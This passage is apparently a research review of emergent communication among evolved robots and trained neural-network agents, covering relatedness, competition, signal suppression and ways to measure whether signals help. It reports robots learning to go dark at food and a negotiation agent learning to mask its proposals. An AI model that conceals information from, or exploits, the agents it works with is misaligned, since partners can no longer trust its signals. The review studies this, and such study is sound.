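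The researchers also evolved populations that could emit blue light but not see it. In these "blind" populations, relatedness had no significant effect on performance, so the differences in the main experiment came from signalling. At r = 0, the sighted robots performed worse than the blind ones, and their light was less informative. The blind robots' light carried some information about the food by accident, because nothing selected against it. Once other robots could use this information, selection among unrelated individuals removed it.

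Hamilton's rule gives a sharp threshold in the two-site example, but reliability in the robots rose gradually, probably because the harm to the sender from attracting another robot varies. A newcomer does almost no harm when two robots are feeding but may take the sender's place when six are. A given level of relatedness can therefore favour signalling in some situations and not in others.

The amount of signalling was a poor guide to its quality. How often robots lit up had no significant correlation with relatedness. Populations that signalled more performed worse when robots were unrelated (a correlation of −0.49) but much better when they were clonal (0.88). There was no significant relationship at the three intermediate levels. When the researchers deducted 4% of a point for each time step a robot was lit, reliability and performance still varied with relatedness in much the same way,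 although signalling frequency became a somewhat better guide. Mitri and colleagues point to a similar difficulty in animals. Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed groups, while ground squirrels give more alarm calls among relatives, and biologists have taken both as signs of reliable signalling.

*Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports the same general pattern in a selection experiment with living bacteria, which coordinate by releasing signalling molecules. In populations that evolved at lower relatedness, a gene involved in producing one of these molecules was less active, and the bacteria grew less well in the test medium. Agreement between such different systems makes it less likely that the effect of relatedness is an artefact of the simulated arena.

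### Poor codes and unused channels in united groups

Aligned interests make useful signals possible, but they do not guarantee the best ones. In Floreano and colleagues' clonal colonies under colony selection, 12 of the 20 replicates evolved robots that lit up near the food and were attracted to blue light. In the other eight, the robots lit up near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. Both codes work, but colonies that signalled food scored an average of 259.6, compared with 197.0 for those that signalled poison. Food signallers can keep their lights on for as long as they feed, and their blue lights remain visible when a crowd of robots hides the food's red light.

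None of these populations switched from one code to the other in the last 200 generations. If robots start lighting up near the food while they still avoid blue light, the signal drives other robots away from the food. If they start approaching blue light while they still signal poison, the signal leads them to the poison. Either change on its own lowers the colony's score, so selection removes it before the other can occur. Lewis's signalling systems are stable for the same reason, but in his systems the alternatives were equally good.

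Populations that signalled poison were less firmly stuck with that code where they used it less consistently, because they had less to lose from disrupting it. Clones under colony selection that signalled poison lit up 82.3% of the time when they detected it. The figure was 18.3% for clones under individual selection and 24.0% for unrelated robots under colony selection. In those two treatments, three replicates and one replicate, respectively, switched from signalling poison to signalling food.

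A designer who evolved only one clonal population would have had roughly a 40% chance of getting the inferior code, even though its members had no conflict of interest. It is safer to evolve several populations from different random starts and compare them. Scoring the groups more strictly would not help, because colony selection was already maintaining the inferior code.

A group whose members share the same interests may also leave its communication channel unused. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) evolved pairs of simulated e-pucks (small robots common in education) that shared a genome and a team score. Each pair had to find a food zone in an arena one metre square, and a robot could detect the zone only by driving over it. Each robot could emit a one-bit signal, and its partner could perceive where the signal came from and how strong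 it was. The score was the average fraction of an episode that the two robots spent on the food, with no bonus for signalling. The value of the information varied, while relatedness and the level of selection stayed the same.

When the controllers also received the direction and proximity of the food, signalling died out by generation 90. The best pair spent 93% of its time on the food, whether the channel was on or off. Without this information, three runs reached almost the same score in different ways. In one, the robots signalled almost only when on the food (a score of 0.588). In another, they evolved no signal and searched separately (0.574). In the third, they signalled almost constantly while away from the food and intermittently while on it, so the signal showed where the partner was (0.600).

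Montes-Gonzalez expected signalling to be more common in a larger arena, where food is harder to find. Two of the three runs again evolved a signal that the partner used, but the three approaches no longer scored equally. The pair that signalled food scored 0.551, the pair without a signal 0.387 and the pair with the beacon 0.229. Switching off the beacon lowered that pair's score further, to 0.082, because its robots had come to depend on the signal, even though they did worse with it than the pair that searched without one. The robots had identical genomes and a shared score, so this poor solution cannot have come from one robot's advantage over the other.

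The study has only three runs for each main condition and one with the compass, all in simulation, so it provides little evidence of how often each strategy arises. The effect of the compass is easier to interpret, since the signal no longer gave the receiver any new information. A silent channel may therefore mean that the agents have no use for it, and a group that does worse with its signals than without them may have no internal conflict. Before attributing either result to competition, a designer should check what each agent can already sense and look at several runs.

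### Does competition between teams improve communication?

So far, competition has been at best harmless. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* that competition from another team makes agents communicate better. Each team in their experiment was a pair of neural networks. One network saw an object with a colour, a style and a shape. The other had to name two of these attributes, and only it knew which two. They exchanged symbols over several rounds, with three symbols for questions and four for answers. Both received a reward of R for a correct answer and lost 10R for a wrong one, so their interests were identical.

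The researchers then linked two such teams in up to three ways. With a relative reward, a team lost 100R instead of 10R if it was wrong while the other was right. With overhearing, each team received the other's symbols about half the time during training. With task sharing, each team also learned the other's object and question. Training stopped when one team, the winner, answered every training example correctly. The researchers then tested the winner on new objects without any information from the other team.

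The researchers ran every condition ten times. A single team without a rival averaged 45.6% on the new objects. A harsher penalty for all mistakes raised this to 49.7%, and a larger network raised it to 53.3%. Because two teams have two chances of a lucky start, the researchers also trained pairs of independent teams and picked the better team from each pair. The table compares these with the linked teams and also gives the mean of the winner and loser.

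| Link between the two teams | Winner (%) | Loser (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 | 48 |
| Relative reward | 68.5 | 43.8 | 56 |
| Overhearing | 65.7 | 23.1 | 44 |
| Overhearing and task sharing | 75.8 | 41.1 | 58 |
| Relative reward and overhearing | 78.3 | 28.3 | 53 |
| All three | 77.2 | 28.9 | 53 |

The winners clearly improved. With all three links, their symbols also carried more information about the partner's choice than those of the better independent team (0.834 against 0.719 on the paper's index). But the losers often did worse as a result. Liang and colleagues describe the losing team as an auxiliary that helps the winner to its own detriment. With a relative reward and overhearing, the winner did about 20 points better than the better of two independent teams, while the loser did 10 points worse than the weaker one. Part of the losers' deficit may have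 arisen because training stopped as soon as the winner had finished.

Whether competition helped therefore depends on the shared task. A designer who wants one good team and can discard the other should look at the winners' column. If the designer will use both teams, the mean matters, and its gains are much smaller. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 11 to 29 points, so differences of a few points between the means could be due to chance.

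*Emergent Communication under Competition* argues that the teams were in practice cooperating, because they helped each other's communication get started and did not compete for the same reward. The reward structure largely supports this. A team that answers correctly gets R whether the other team is right or wrong, and it benefits from the other team's failure only when it also answers incorrectly.

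The accuracies support the same conclusion. Overhearing combined with task sharing gave the highest mean accuracy, and that condition has no relative reward, so each team's reward depended only on its own answer. Overhearing and task sharing both pass information from one team to the other. Relative reward alone also helped, but this may not be due to rivalry, since the penalty for mistakes grows as the other team improves. The baseline with a constant, harsher penalty does not reproduce that gradual change.

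Liang and colleagues anticipate part of the objection by distinguishing competition for resources, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, from competition for performance, in which both sides can improve. They claim to study only the latter. Their experiment is good evidence that training alongside another team can help the team that finishes first, but it is not evidence that agents communicate better when they have to compete for something scarce.

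### Which kinds of competition help and which harm

Floreano and colleagues' colonies faced harder competition than these teams did. Under colony selection, 100 colonies competed for 20 places. Signalling within colonies was still useful, even among unrelated robots. Each colony foraged separately, so its lights could not help a rival colony. Signals can therefore be useful despite competition for a scarce resource, as long as the rivals do not signal to each other. The experiment cannot show that this rivalry improved the signals, because it had no treatment in which colonies did not compete.

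Competition does harm when a sender's rivals can perceive its signals, their gain comes at its expense, and selection counts only the sender's own score. Unrelated robots under individual selection met all three conditions, and both robot experiments found that signalling left these groups worse off than having no usable channel. Competition for food was not enough to cause this harm without the other conditions. Clones under individual selection also competed for the same places at the food, but their signals helped the colony because each genome benefited from whichever of its copies was feeding.

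Rival teams that share a channel are a harder case, which none of these experiments settles. If two colonies foraged in one arena and could see each other's lights, members of the same colony would share an interest that conflicted with the other colony's. A light that guided colony members to the food would also guide their rivals. Colony selection might then favour hiding the food from everyone, or using a code that only members could read. Overhearing did not necessarily create this problem for Liang and colleagues' teams, because a correct answer earned the same reward whatever the rival had learned.

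Designers who train networks by reward face similar choices. Rewarding every agent with the group's total corresponds to group scoring. *Emergent Communication under Competition* reports that negotiating agents in earlier work by Cao and colleagues learned to communicate when they shared a reward but not when each kept its own. Training several agents as copies of one network resembles cloning, since the shared weights change in response to everyone's rewards. The paper notes that Singh and colleagues shared weights in this way between agents that were supposed to be opponents. Sharing weights may therefore make two agents less competitive than their opposed rewards would suggest.

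If the designer controls reproduction, the safest starting point is to use clones and score them as a group. If the agents have to differ, group scoring can still support useful signals, though selection may be less efficient. If only individual scores are available, the designer can estimate how much a signal lowers its sender's score (c) and raises its receivers' scores (b), then compare c/b with the relatedness in the group. The estimate should cover crowded conditions as well as average ones, because crowding creates the greatest incentive to mislead.

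In some populations, the designer can use neither option. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2025) reviews swarms that continue to learn after deployment by passing control parameters from robot to robot. Optimising a swarm of clones requires a central coordinator, which these swarms lack. An alternative is to reward each robot for what it adds to the group's result, but calculating this exactly requires evaluating every subset of robots, and the number of subsets doubles with each robot added. In practice, each robot estimates its own performance from what it can observe locally. Parameters that score well on this estimate spread, so if the estimate diverges from the shared task, the competition between individuals that the designer avoided during training can return after deployment.

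## Following the signals as they evolve: concealment and false signals

In Floreano and colleagues' experiments, competition between individuals led unrelated robots to evolve light signals that did the colony more harm than good. A designer who looks only at the final generation cannot tell how this happened. If robots rarely light up near food, their ancestors may never have given away its location, or they may have done so until selection reduced the signalling. To tell these histories apart, the designer has to record the signals, the responses to them and the payoffs throughout training.

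### How a random light became a cue and then faded

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) follows this process generation by generation. The experiment used the same arena, again with groups of ten unrelated robots, individual selection and room for eight robots at the food. Twenty populations evolved separately for 500 generations.

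They began with a control experiment in which the robots could see blue light but could not control their own, which came on at random half the time. From the third generation onwards, there was still significantly more blue light around the food than elsewhere in the arena, because robots that found the food stayed there. After generation 9, the robots were significantly attracted to blue light, which had become a cue for food.

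Mitri and colleagues measured how much the light revealed with an index like the one in their study of relatedness, again running from 0 to 1. At every time step until a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its field of view by the amount of blue light and noted which one contained the food. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of time steps in which the food lay in the brightest quarter, the next brightest and so on, the remaining uncertainty is H = −Σ p ln p. The index is then

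I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4.

In the main experiment, the genome also controlled the light. For the first three generations, the robots lit up about half the time wherever they were. As they became better at finding food, the information in the light increased and peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. The index would have this value if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16%. But robots that lit up at the food were now attracting competitors, so selection favoured robots that stayed dark there. Information fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52, the robots were consistently less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

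The robots' response changed later than the signal. To measure attraction, the researchers again placed each robot near a stationary lit one, and over ten trials subtracted the share of trials in which it moved away from the share in which it moved closer. Attraction kept rising until generation 36, twenty generations after the peak in information, and then declined until about generation 200. It averaged 0.06 from generation 36 to the end, compared with 0.2 in the control experiment. Someone who inspected these populations only at generation 16 would have thought the robots were learning to share the location of food. An inspection at generation 500 would not have shown that the lights had ever been more informative.

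### Why some information survived

Although selection worked against revealing the food's location, the index never reached zero, and the robots never entirely stopped following the light. Mitri and colleagues explain this by the link between signal and response. Lighting up at the food harms a robot only if others come. When the others respond strongly, a mutation that keeps a robot dark at the food gives it a large advantage. As more robots go dark, the light becomes less useful to follow, the others respond less, and the advantage shrinks. Eventually, new mutations that make robots light up at the food arise about as fast as selection removes them.

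The researchers tested part of this explanation by estimating how strongly selection favoured darkness near the food in each generation. This selection tended to be stronger when the robots were more attracted to light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. The result supports the explanation, but other causes may also have contributed.

One such cause is the crowd. Suppose eight robots are feeding, each lit 12% of the time, which is close to the average at the end of the experiment. Two others are searching, each lit half the time. On average, about one robot is lit at the food and one elsewhere. Since the food takes up only 2.4% of the arena, heading for blue light is still better than wandering at random.

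A further experiment reduced the rates of mutation and recombination a hundredfold from generation 250 onwards. With rates this low from the start, the robots would not have learned to forage. If mutation sustains the remaining light, lowering the rates should reduce it. The robots did light up less near the food, 8% of the time instead of 12%, but neither the information in the light nor the attraction to it fell detectably. With fewer mutations to disrupt their foraging, more robots gathered at the food, and the larger crowd made up for the reduced signalling.

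Weak selection also left the robots very different from one another. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Their responses to blue light varied just as much. On balance, 32.6% moved away from it, and 36.1% were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. Most of this variation in response was within populations, since the standard deviation averaged 0.15 within a population and was 0.16 across all the robots. The low average attraction therefore does not mean that a typical robot was indifferent to light. If a designer copied a few robots from such a population into a new swarm, the new swarm could signal quite differently from the original population.

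### Do conflicts make signals louder?

The robots at the food did best if nobody responded, so selection made them signal less. Other senders benefit from a response even though the receiver would do better not to respond. A dog too weak to fight, for example, gains if its bared teeth scare off a stronger rival. In 1984, the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins predicted that such conflicts would lead to an arms race, with senders becoming more manipulative, receivers becoming more sceptical, and signals taking ever more effort to produce. If both sides gain from the response, Krebs and Dawkins expected "conspiratorial whispers", signals that take as little effort as possible while still being detectable.

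Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, found no formal model of this argument and built one. A state is high (the sender has found food, say) or low with equal probability, and the sender knows which. The sender can stay silent or signal, which reduces its payoff by C_S. The receiver can do nothing or respond, which reduces its payoff by C_R. A response adds P_S to the sender's payoff and P_R to the receiver's if the state is high, and nothing to either if it is low.

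Honest signals and trusting receivers are evolutionarily stable only if P_S exceeds C_S and P_R exceeds C_R. Both sides must therefore gain, unlike in the food example, where P_S is negative.

To see whether communication might appear outside these limits, Noble simulated populations of 100 agents for 500 generations. He tried every combination of whole-number values of P_S and P_R from −5 to 5, with both costs set to 1. No stable communication evolved when interests conflicted, even in populations that began with honest signals. Populations that began in silence sometimes stayed silent even though both sides would have gained from signals. This happened when P_R was more than twice C_R. A receiver that always responds loses C_R every time and gets P_R half the time, so it gains on average without any signal, and the sender has no reason to send one.

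To test the prediction about cost, Noble ran a second simulation in which stronger signals cost more and receivers responded only to signals above a threshold that also evolved. Signal costs and thresholds were high when the sender gained a lot from a response and the receiver gained little, and both fell as the receiver's gain increased. Low-cost and costly signals therefore evolved, but only where both sides gained. Noble concludes that his results neither support nor contradict the prediction that signals will be costly under conflict, because no signalling lasted there. Short-lived communication appeared, however, at the edge of the cooperative region, for example with P_S = 5 and P_R = 0.

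*Co-operative and competitive signalling*, a longer treatment of the same model, shows how manipulation can begin. In one variant, receivers earned a separate bonus for having a low threshold, as they might if the same sense also helped them find food. In another, their thresholds mutated at a tenth of the usual rate. In both variants, some senders got responses that harmed the receivers in the signalling game, and their signals were the most costly, as Krebs and Dawkins had predicted. But when the thresholds mutated slowly, their average was about the same as in the original simulation, so a simple delay in the receivers' evolution does not fully explain the result.

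Other changes did not help manipulative or altruistic signals evolve. Adding noise to the signals never produced communication where it had not evolved before. Arranging the agents on a grid, where they interacted and bred with their neighbours, did not lead senders to signal at their own expense. Communication almost disappeared when senders wanted a response in the low state as well as the high one.

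The result also depends on how one defines a conflict. *Co-operative and competitive signalling* classifies interests by what a response is worth when the state is high. Before the state is known, a sender would prefer a receiver that always responds, and a receiver would prefer an honest sender. If that counts as a conflict, all the signalling in these simulations evolved despite a conflict. Under either definition, someone who sees signals in a population grow stronger while receivers become harder to convince has reason to check whether responding still benefits the receivers.

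### When one side runs out of alternatives

Slowly mutating receivers were easier to manipulate, but changing slowly can also be an advantage. In *When Less is More*, Vieira and Fontanari (2025) study a game in which a sender sees the result of a coin toss and reports it truthfully or falsely, and a receiver believes or disbelieves the report. The sender gains b_s if the receiver gets the answer wrong and loses c_s otherwise. The receiver gains b_r for the right answer and loses c_r for the wrong one.

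| Sender's report | Receiver believes | Receiver disbelieves |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Sender b_s, receiver −c_r | Sender −c_s, receiver b_r |
| Truth | Sender −c_s, receiver b_r | Sender b_s, receiver −c_r |

Let x be the share of liars among senders and y the share of believers among receivers. In an infinite population, up to a common scaling of time, they change at the rates

dx/dt = (b_s + c_s) x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

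dy/dt = −(b_r + c_r) y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Lying spreads while most receivers believe the signals, but receivers grow less trusting when most senders lie. This produces the same kind of cycle as in the food example. The same population may look honest or dishonest, and trusting or suspicious, depending on when training stops.

In a finite population, the cycling ends. Vieira and Fontanari let agents copy more successful agents in the same role, with no mutation to bring back a lost strategy. With 1,000 senders and 1,000 receivers, the simulations followed the cycle for about one turn, then drifted away until a single strategy remained in each role. The average time this took grew in proportion to the population size.

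The role with less at stake tends to win. An agent's stake is the difference between its payoffs for success and failure, which is b_s + c_s for senders and b_r + c_r for receivers. Agents with more at stake copy successful strategies faster, so their role usually loses one of its two strategies first. Agents in the other role still have both strategies available and settle on the one that exploits their opponents. In the limit of a very large population, the role with less at stake is certain to win.

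In the food example, the sender has 3 at stake and the receiver 7. If senders could only use the honest code or the false one, and receivers could only follow the light or read it backwards, the model would predict that the senders win. The receiver would go to the empty site on every trip, and the pair would collect 10 units of food, less than the average of 12 from silence or endless cycling.

When the starting conditions favor neither outcome, senders who win are as likely to end up telling the truth to receivers who disbelieve them as lying to receivers who believe them. In the first case, every report is true but every receiver is misled, so checking the reports for falsehoods would not reveal the problem.

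This outcome is permanent only because the model has no mutation. If one mutant receiver read the signals the other way, it would always be right, and its strategy would spread. Receivers could also protect themselves by ignoring the signal, but the model does not allow this. The result is therefore most relevant to populations that have lost their variation, for instance because a designer kept copying the best performers without adding new variants.

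### Early accidents and later competition

Chance can also decide which signals a population uses before it meets any competition. In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller evolved 20 populations of foraging robots under identical conditions for 1,000 generations. Each population had 100 groups of 20 clones, so there was no conflict within a group. The robots could detect food only when on top of it, and they could emit blue and green light.

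All 20 populations evolved to show one colour on the food. In 11 of them, the robots hardly used the second colour, but in the remaining nine they showed it while searching elsewhere, as a sign that there was no food there. The two kinds of population began to diverge within the first ten generations. From early on, robots in the populations with two signals showed the second colour away from the food at least as often as they showed the first colour on it, and they came to rely on both.

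To confirm this, the researchers blocked individual signals in every generation. Blocking the second colour away from the food lowered performance in the two-signal populations in every generation after the first, but never had a significant effect in the others. On their own, the one-signal populations scored 0.196 on average and the two-signal populations 0.168. None of the two-signal populations switched to the better code, probably for the same reason that Floreano and colleagues' clones stayed with poison signals.

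Wischmann and colleagues then put ten robots from one population in the same arena as ten from another, with room for at most 14 at the food. Scores fell by 43.6%, to 0.111, in the one-signal populations, but by only 16.1%, to 0.140, in the two-signal populations. The less efficient two-signal code was more robust to competition, although none of the populations had evolved against rivals.

A designer who tested each population separately and chose the best would therefore have picked the wrong kind for a shared arena. The robots did not evolve any further during these contests, so selection did not cause the change in ranking. Signals that evolved without conflict can perform badly as soon as strangers arrive, before either side has had time to learn to conceal or deceive.

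### Concealment in a negotiation game

Neural networks trained by reward can also learn to conceal information. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each game had zero to five of each item, and each agent had its own private values for them, from 0 to 10 per unit. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game on its turn by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they failed to agree within a randomly chosen limit of 4 to 10 turns, both got nothing.

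In one recorded game there were five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. A valued them at 8, 7 and 1 per unit, and B at 8, 3 and 2. B last proposed taking four peppers and a cherry, which would give B 35 and A 37, for a total of 72 out of a possible 77. This division works well because A gets most of the cherries, and neither agent can know in advance that A values them more than B does.

Cao and colleagues varied what the agents could see. When the proposal channel was open, each agent saw the division the other had proposed. When the linguistic channel was open, they exchanged strings of arbitrary symbols, which were cheap talk. When both were closed, an agent could still accept a proposal but could not see it.

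Agents that were rewarded only for their own items learned to compromise when they could see proposals, but symbols did not help them. They obtained 75% of the best possible joint reward with the linguistic channel alone and 77% without communication, and their messages were mostly a single repeated symbol. Agents that shared their rewards reached 99% with symbols and 95% without. The researchers concluded that self-interested agents had difficulty using cheap talk to exchange meaningful information, and that cooperation was necessary for language to emerge.

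Noukhovitch and colleagues re-ran the game in *Emergent Communication under Competition* and suspected a different cause. When neither agent could see the other's proposals, A, which moved first, took most of the reward, whereas B had dominated in the original experiment. When the agents could see each other's proposals, they shared the reward almost equally, so A had a good reason to keep its proposals hidden. Opening the linguistic channel barely changed the rewards. Cao and colleagues had found a roughly equal but unstable split with that channel, but Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce it, even with the original team's help.

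A further experiment tested whether A was unable to communicate or had learned not to, by making honesty very easy. Each agent now chose which of the three numbers in its proposal to reveal or mask, instead of composing a string of symbols. Revealing all three required only a constant output. B revealed much of its proposals, but A learned to mask everything, and the rewards stayed the same as under silence. This is good evidence of suppression, because an agent that only had trouble inventing a code could have revealed its proposals without one.

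The researchers then changed how the game ended. Accepting an offer had been too easy for B, which learned to agree to whatever A proposed. In the new version, agents could no longer accept an offer, and the game ended only when one agent matched the proposal the other had just made. This was difficult without communication, so both agents did equally badly and A lost its advantage. With the linguistic channel open, both did better on average than without communication, even though each was still rewarded only for its own items.

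With this change, self-interested agents learned to use cheap talk in this game, which supports the view that A's advantage had prevented them before. However, the change worked by making silence worse for A. The total reward with the linguistic channel was still low, and training remained somewhat chaotic. A designer should also compare the new total with the original game's total, since agents can gain from communication in a game that has become harder for both of them.

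### Telling suppression, deception and lost trust apart

A channel may stop helping because senders conceal information, because they mislead receivers, or because receivers no longer respond to signals worth following. Researchers can often distinguish these cases using records of the signals and responses, but not using the group's total alone.

| What has happened | Information in the signals | Receivers' response | Payoffs compared with silence |
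|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Falls, especially in situations where sharing costs the sender | Weakens later, as the signals become less useful | Close to silence for both |
| Deception | May stay high, but the usual response is now the wrong one | Stays strong until receivers adapt | Sender gains, receiver loses |
| Lost trust | Still present, or has returned | Weak even when the signals are accurate | Close to silence for both |

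The order of events matters most when payoffs are close to those under silence. Among the robots, information began to fall in generation 16 and attraction in generation 36, so the receivers were reacting to a cue that had already become less useful. If attraction had fallen while the light still clearly indicated where the food was, the receivers would have changed first. Lost trust can also follow a period of deception, in which case the receivers' earlier payoffs should be lower than they would have been under silence.

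An information index alone can miss deception. The index that Mitri and colleagues used has the same value whether the food usually lies in the brightest quarter or the darkest, since both patterns are equally predictable. The designer also has to look at how often the food lies in each of the four quarters and check whether receivers that follow the signal do better than receivers that ignore it.

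Descriptions of the robots have not always distinguished concealment from false signals. National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* reported the 2009 experiment as deception, whereas the paper's title calls it information suppression. The paper's term fits better because the robots mainly changed by going dark at the food, and the remaining light was still somewhat informative.

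## Measuring whether the signals help the group

A designer can't tell whether signals help the group just from a record of how they changed during training, because performance can rise throughout training even while the signals do harm, as it did with Floreano and colleagues' unrelated robots. The designer needs several comparisons, since each measures something slightly different. It makes sense to start with the group's total performance, then look at what information the signals carry, who acts on them and who gains.

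### Training a matched population without the channel

The basic comparison is with a silenced-channel control, a matched population trained without the channel. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) used this control in a game for two neural networks. In each game, one network received a description of a fruit, and the other received descriptions of two tools. They exchanged symbols until one of them picked a tool, and both earned a point if it was the better tool for that fruit. For the control, the researchers replaced every message with the same fixed symbol, which kept the networks the same size.

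Networks with no memory of earlier turns chose correctly in 96.9% of games with messages and 84.8% without, so messages added 12 percentage points. A comparison with random guessing (about 50%) would greatly overstate the benefit. Pairs without messages did well because some tools suit most fruits, and the agent holding the tools learned to pick the one that was more useful on average. When the networks could remember earlier turns, messages added 9 points (97.4% against 88.5%).

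These averages cover only the training runs that the researchers counted as successful, so they indicate what a channel can add when training works. A designer who plans to train only one population should use an average that includes the failed runs.

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) treat a higher reward with the channel than without it as sufficient but not necessary evidence of communication. Agents may communicate and still earn no more than silent agents that have settled on a convention. If the total reward is the same with and without the channel, the channel adds nothing to the shared task, however much the agents use it.

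Agents may still get information from one another after one channel is removed. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to gather apples in a grid world, at first without any message channel. One agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so its neighbours could infer from its movements that there was an apple outside their own field of view. A control without lights measures how much the lights help, but agents in it may still learn a great deal from one another's movements.

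### Scrambling or blocking messages after training

Training agents without the channel shows whether having it was worthwhile. Interfering with the messages of agents that have already finished training takes less work, but it shows only how much they have come to depend on the channel. Montes-Gonzalez's robots with the beacon did worse when he switched it off, which makes the beacon look valuable, but the pair that had evolved no signal did better than those robots did even with the beacon on.

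Blocking messages can also put agents in a situation they weren't trained for. Suppose the receivers in the food example have always seen a light before setting out, and stay put without one. Blocking an honest light then lowers the group total from 14 to 10, because only the sender feeds. Foragers trained without the light collect 12, so the light really adds 2, but the blocking test suggests it adds 4. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so setting messages to zero may make them fail even if the messages contained nothing useful.

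Scrambling is a gentler test, in which the designer gives receivers messages from other episodes. These messages look familiar but are unrelated to the current situation. In the food example, scrambling lowers the total from 14 to 12 if the light was honest and raises it from 10 to 12 if the light was false. A rise in the total is a strong sign that the signals were misleading receivers.

Scrambling the signals still does not show how well the agents would have done if they had trained without them. If the food is on the left on 80% of trips, receivers trained without a light will always go left and find it 80% of the time. Receivers trained with an accurate light learn to follow its colour instead, so when the colours are taken from other trips, they find the food only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training from scratch with and without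 the channel to measure how much communication improves the reward.

### Do the messages carry information, and does anyone use it?

Lowe and colleagues divide the other common measures into those of positive signalling and those of positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour. Most agents with a channel do both to some degree, so it is more useful to measure how much they do each than whether they do.

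A widely used measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

Here p(a, m) is the share of episodes in which the agent sends m and then does a. The value is 0 if messages and actions are unrelated. In the food example, with logarithms to base 2, the honest and false lights both score 1 bit, because in each case the colour always reveals which way the sender will go.

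Speaker consistency can be high even if nobody receives the messages. Lowe and colleagues showed this with pairs of neural-network agents whose interests partly overlapped. In each round, both agents saw a new table of random payoffs, exchanged messages and chose their actions simultaneously. One agent appeared to announce its next action. The researchers then trained new pairs in which each agent received a random symbol instead of its partner's message. The table gives speaker consistency for payoff tables of three sizes.

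| Training condition | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Partner receives random symbols | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Speaker consistency was about the same when the messages never reached the partner, so the agents cannot have learned to send them to influence the partner. The researchers attribute this to the network's design. Its internal layers learn to separate situations that call for different actions. If the message output uses the same layers, messages will tend to differ between those situations too, even if that output is untrained. Such a message is a cue rather than a signal under the definitions used here.

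Speaker consistency can also miss informative messages. An agent that reports what it saw earlier may score 0 because its message does not predict its next action, so the designer has to choose a quantity that the messages might plausibly be about. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, lists speaker consistency as a way to assess whether a language is informative, which is reasonable if it isn't taken as evidence that messages affect receivers. Speaker consistency is also poor evidence if training has directly encouraged it. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a training loss for positive signalling, and agents trained with it should score well whether or not their messages help anyone.

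Listening is harder to measure because a receiver may respond to the same message in different ways. Suppose a red light means "the same site as last time" and a blue light means "the other site". The receiver uses the light on every trip, but over many trips it goes left and right equally often after either color. Instantaneous coordination, the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's next action, would be 0 because it averages over situations.

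Lowe and colleagues propose measuring the causal influence of communication. The experimenter substitutes each possible message in turn, keeps the receiver's other inputs fixed, and calculates how much the probabilities of the receiver's actions change. In the games with random payoffs, changing the message made almost no difference in 89.3% of the 2 × 2 games and 99.9% of the 8 × 8 games. A separate network could predict the partner's action about as well from the payoffs alone, so the messages had little to add.

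Causal influence scores should be compared with a baseline. With four possible messages, causal influence averaged 1.408, but the lowest possible value in these results was 1.386 rather than 0, so the messages had almost no influence. Another useful baseline is the score for agents that cannot communicate, which Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated for a similar measure. Without messages, the fruit holder's influence on the tool holder was 0.133, and the tool holder's influence on the fruit holder was 0.05. With messages, the figures were 5.0 and 3.9, and in 88% of games each agent influenced the other at least once.

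The simple version of causal influence measures only a message's effect on the receiver's next action, so it misses a warning that the receiver acts on later. Averages can also hide rare but important messages. In one of Jaques and colleagues' experiments, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps, and messages and responses were closely linked only at those moments.

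A more fundamental problem is that a signal can influence a receiver without informing or benefiting it. A receiver that follows a randomly coloured light is strongly influenced, even though the light carries no information. Following the false light shows equally strong influence, but the receiver would do better by guessing. The designer has to look at payoffs to tell these cases apart.

### Comparing each side's payoff with silence

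An improvement in the group's total can also conceal which agent lost out. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues ran a second version of the circular game, in which the two agents' targets are b degrees apart. This time, the sender transmitted a number instead of a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. Its network set the mean and variance of a bell-shaped distribution, and the message was a random draw from that distribution.

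These continuous messages had lower total error than the symbols. But in the best runs at b = 120 and b = 150, the receiver got close to its own target and left the sender with an error of about b, which is worse than the sender would have done by staying silent. The researchers conclude that the receiver was extracting the information against the sender's interests. At b = 120, for example, total error alone does not show that communicating left the sender worse off.

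| Outcome at b = 120 | Sender's error | Receiver's error | Sum | Sum of squares | Do both gain over silence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 90 | 90 | 180 | 16,200 | n/a |
| Even split | 60 | 60 | 120 | 7,200 | Yes |
| Exploited sender | 120 | 0 | 120 | 14,400 | No |

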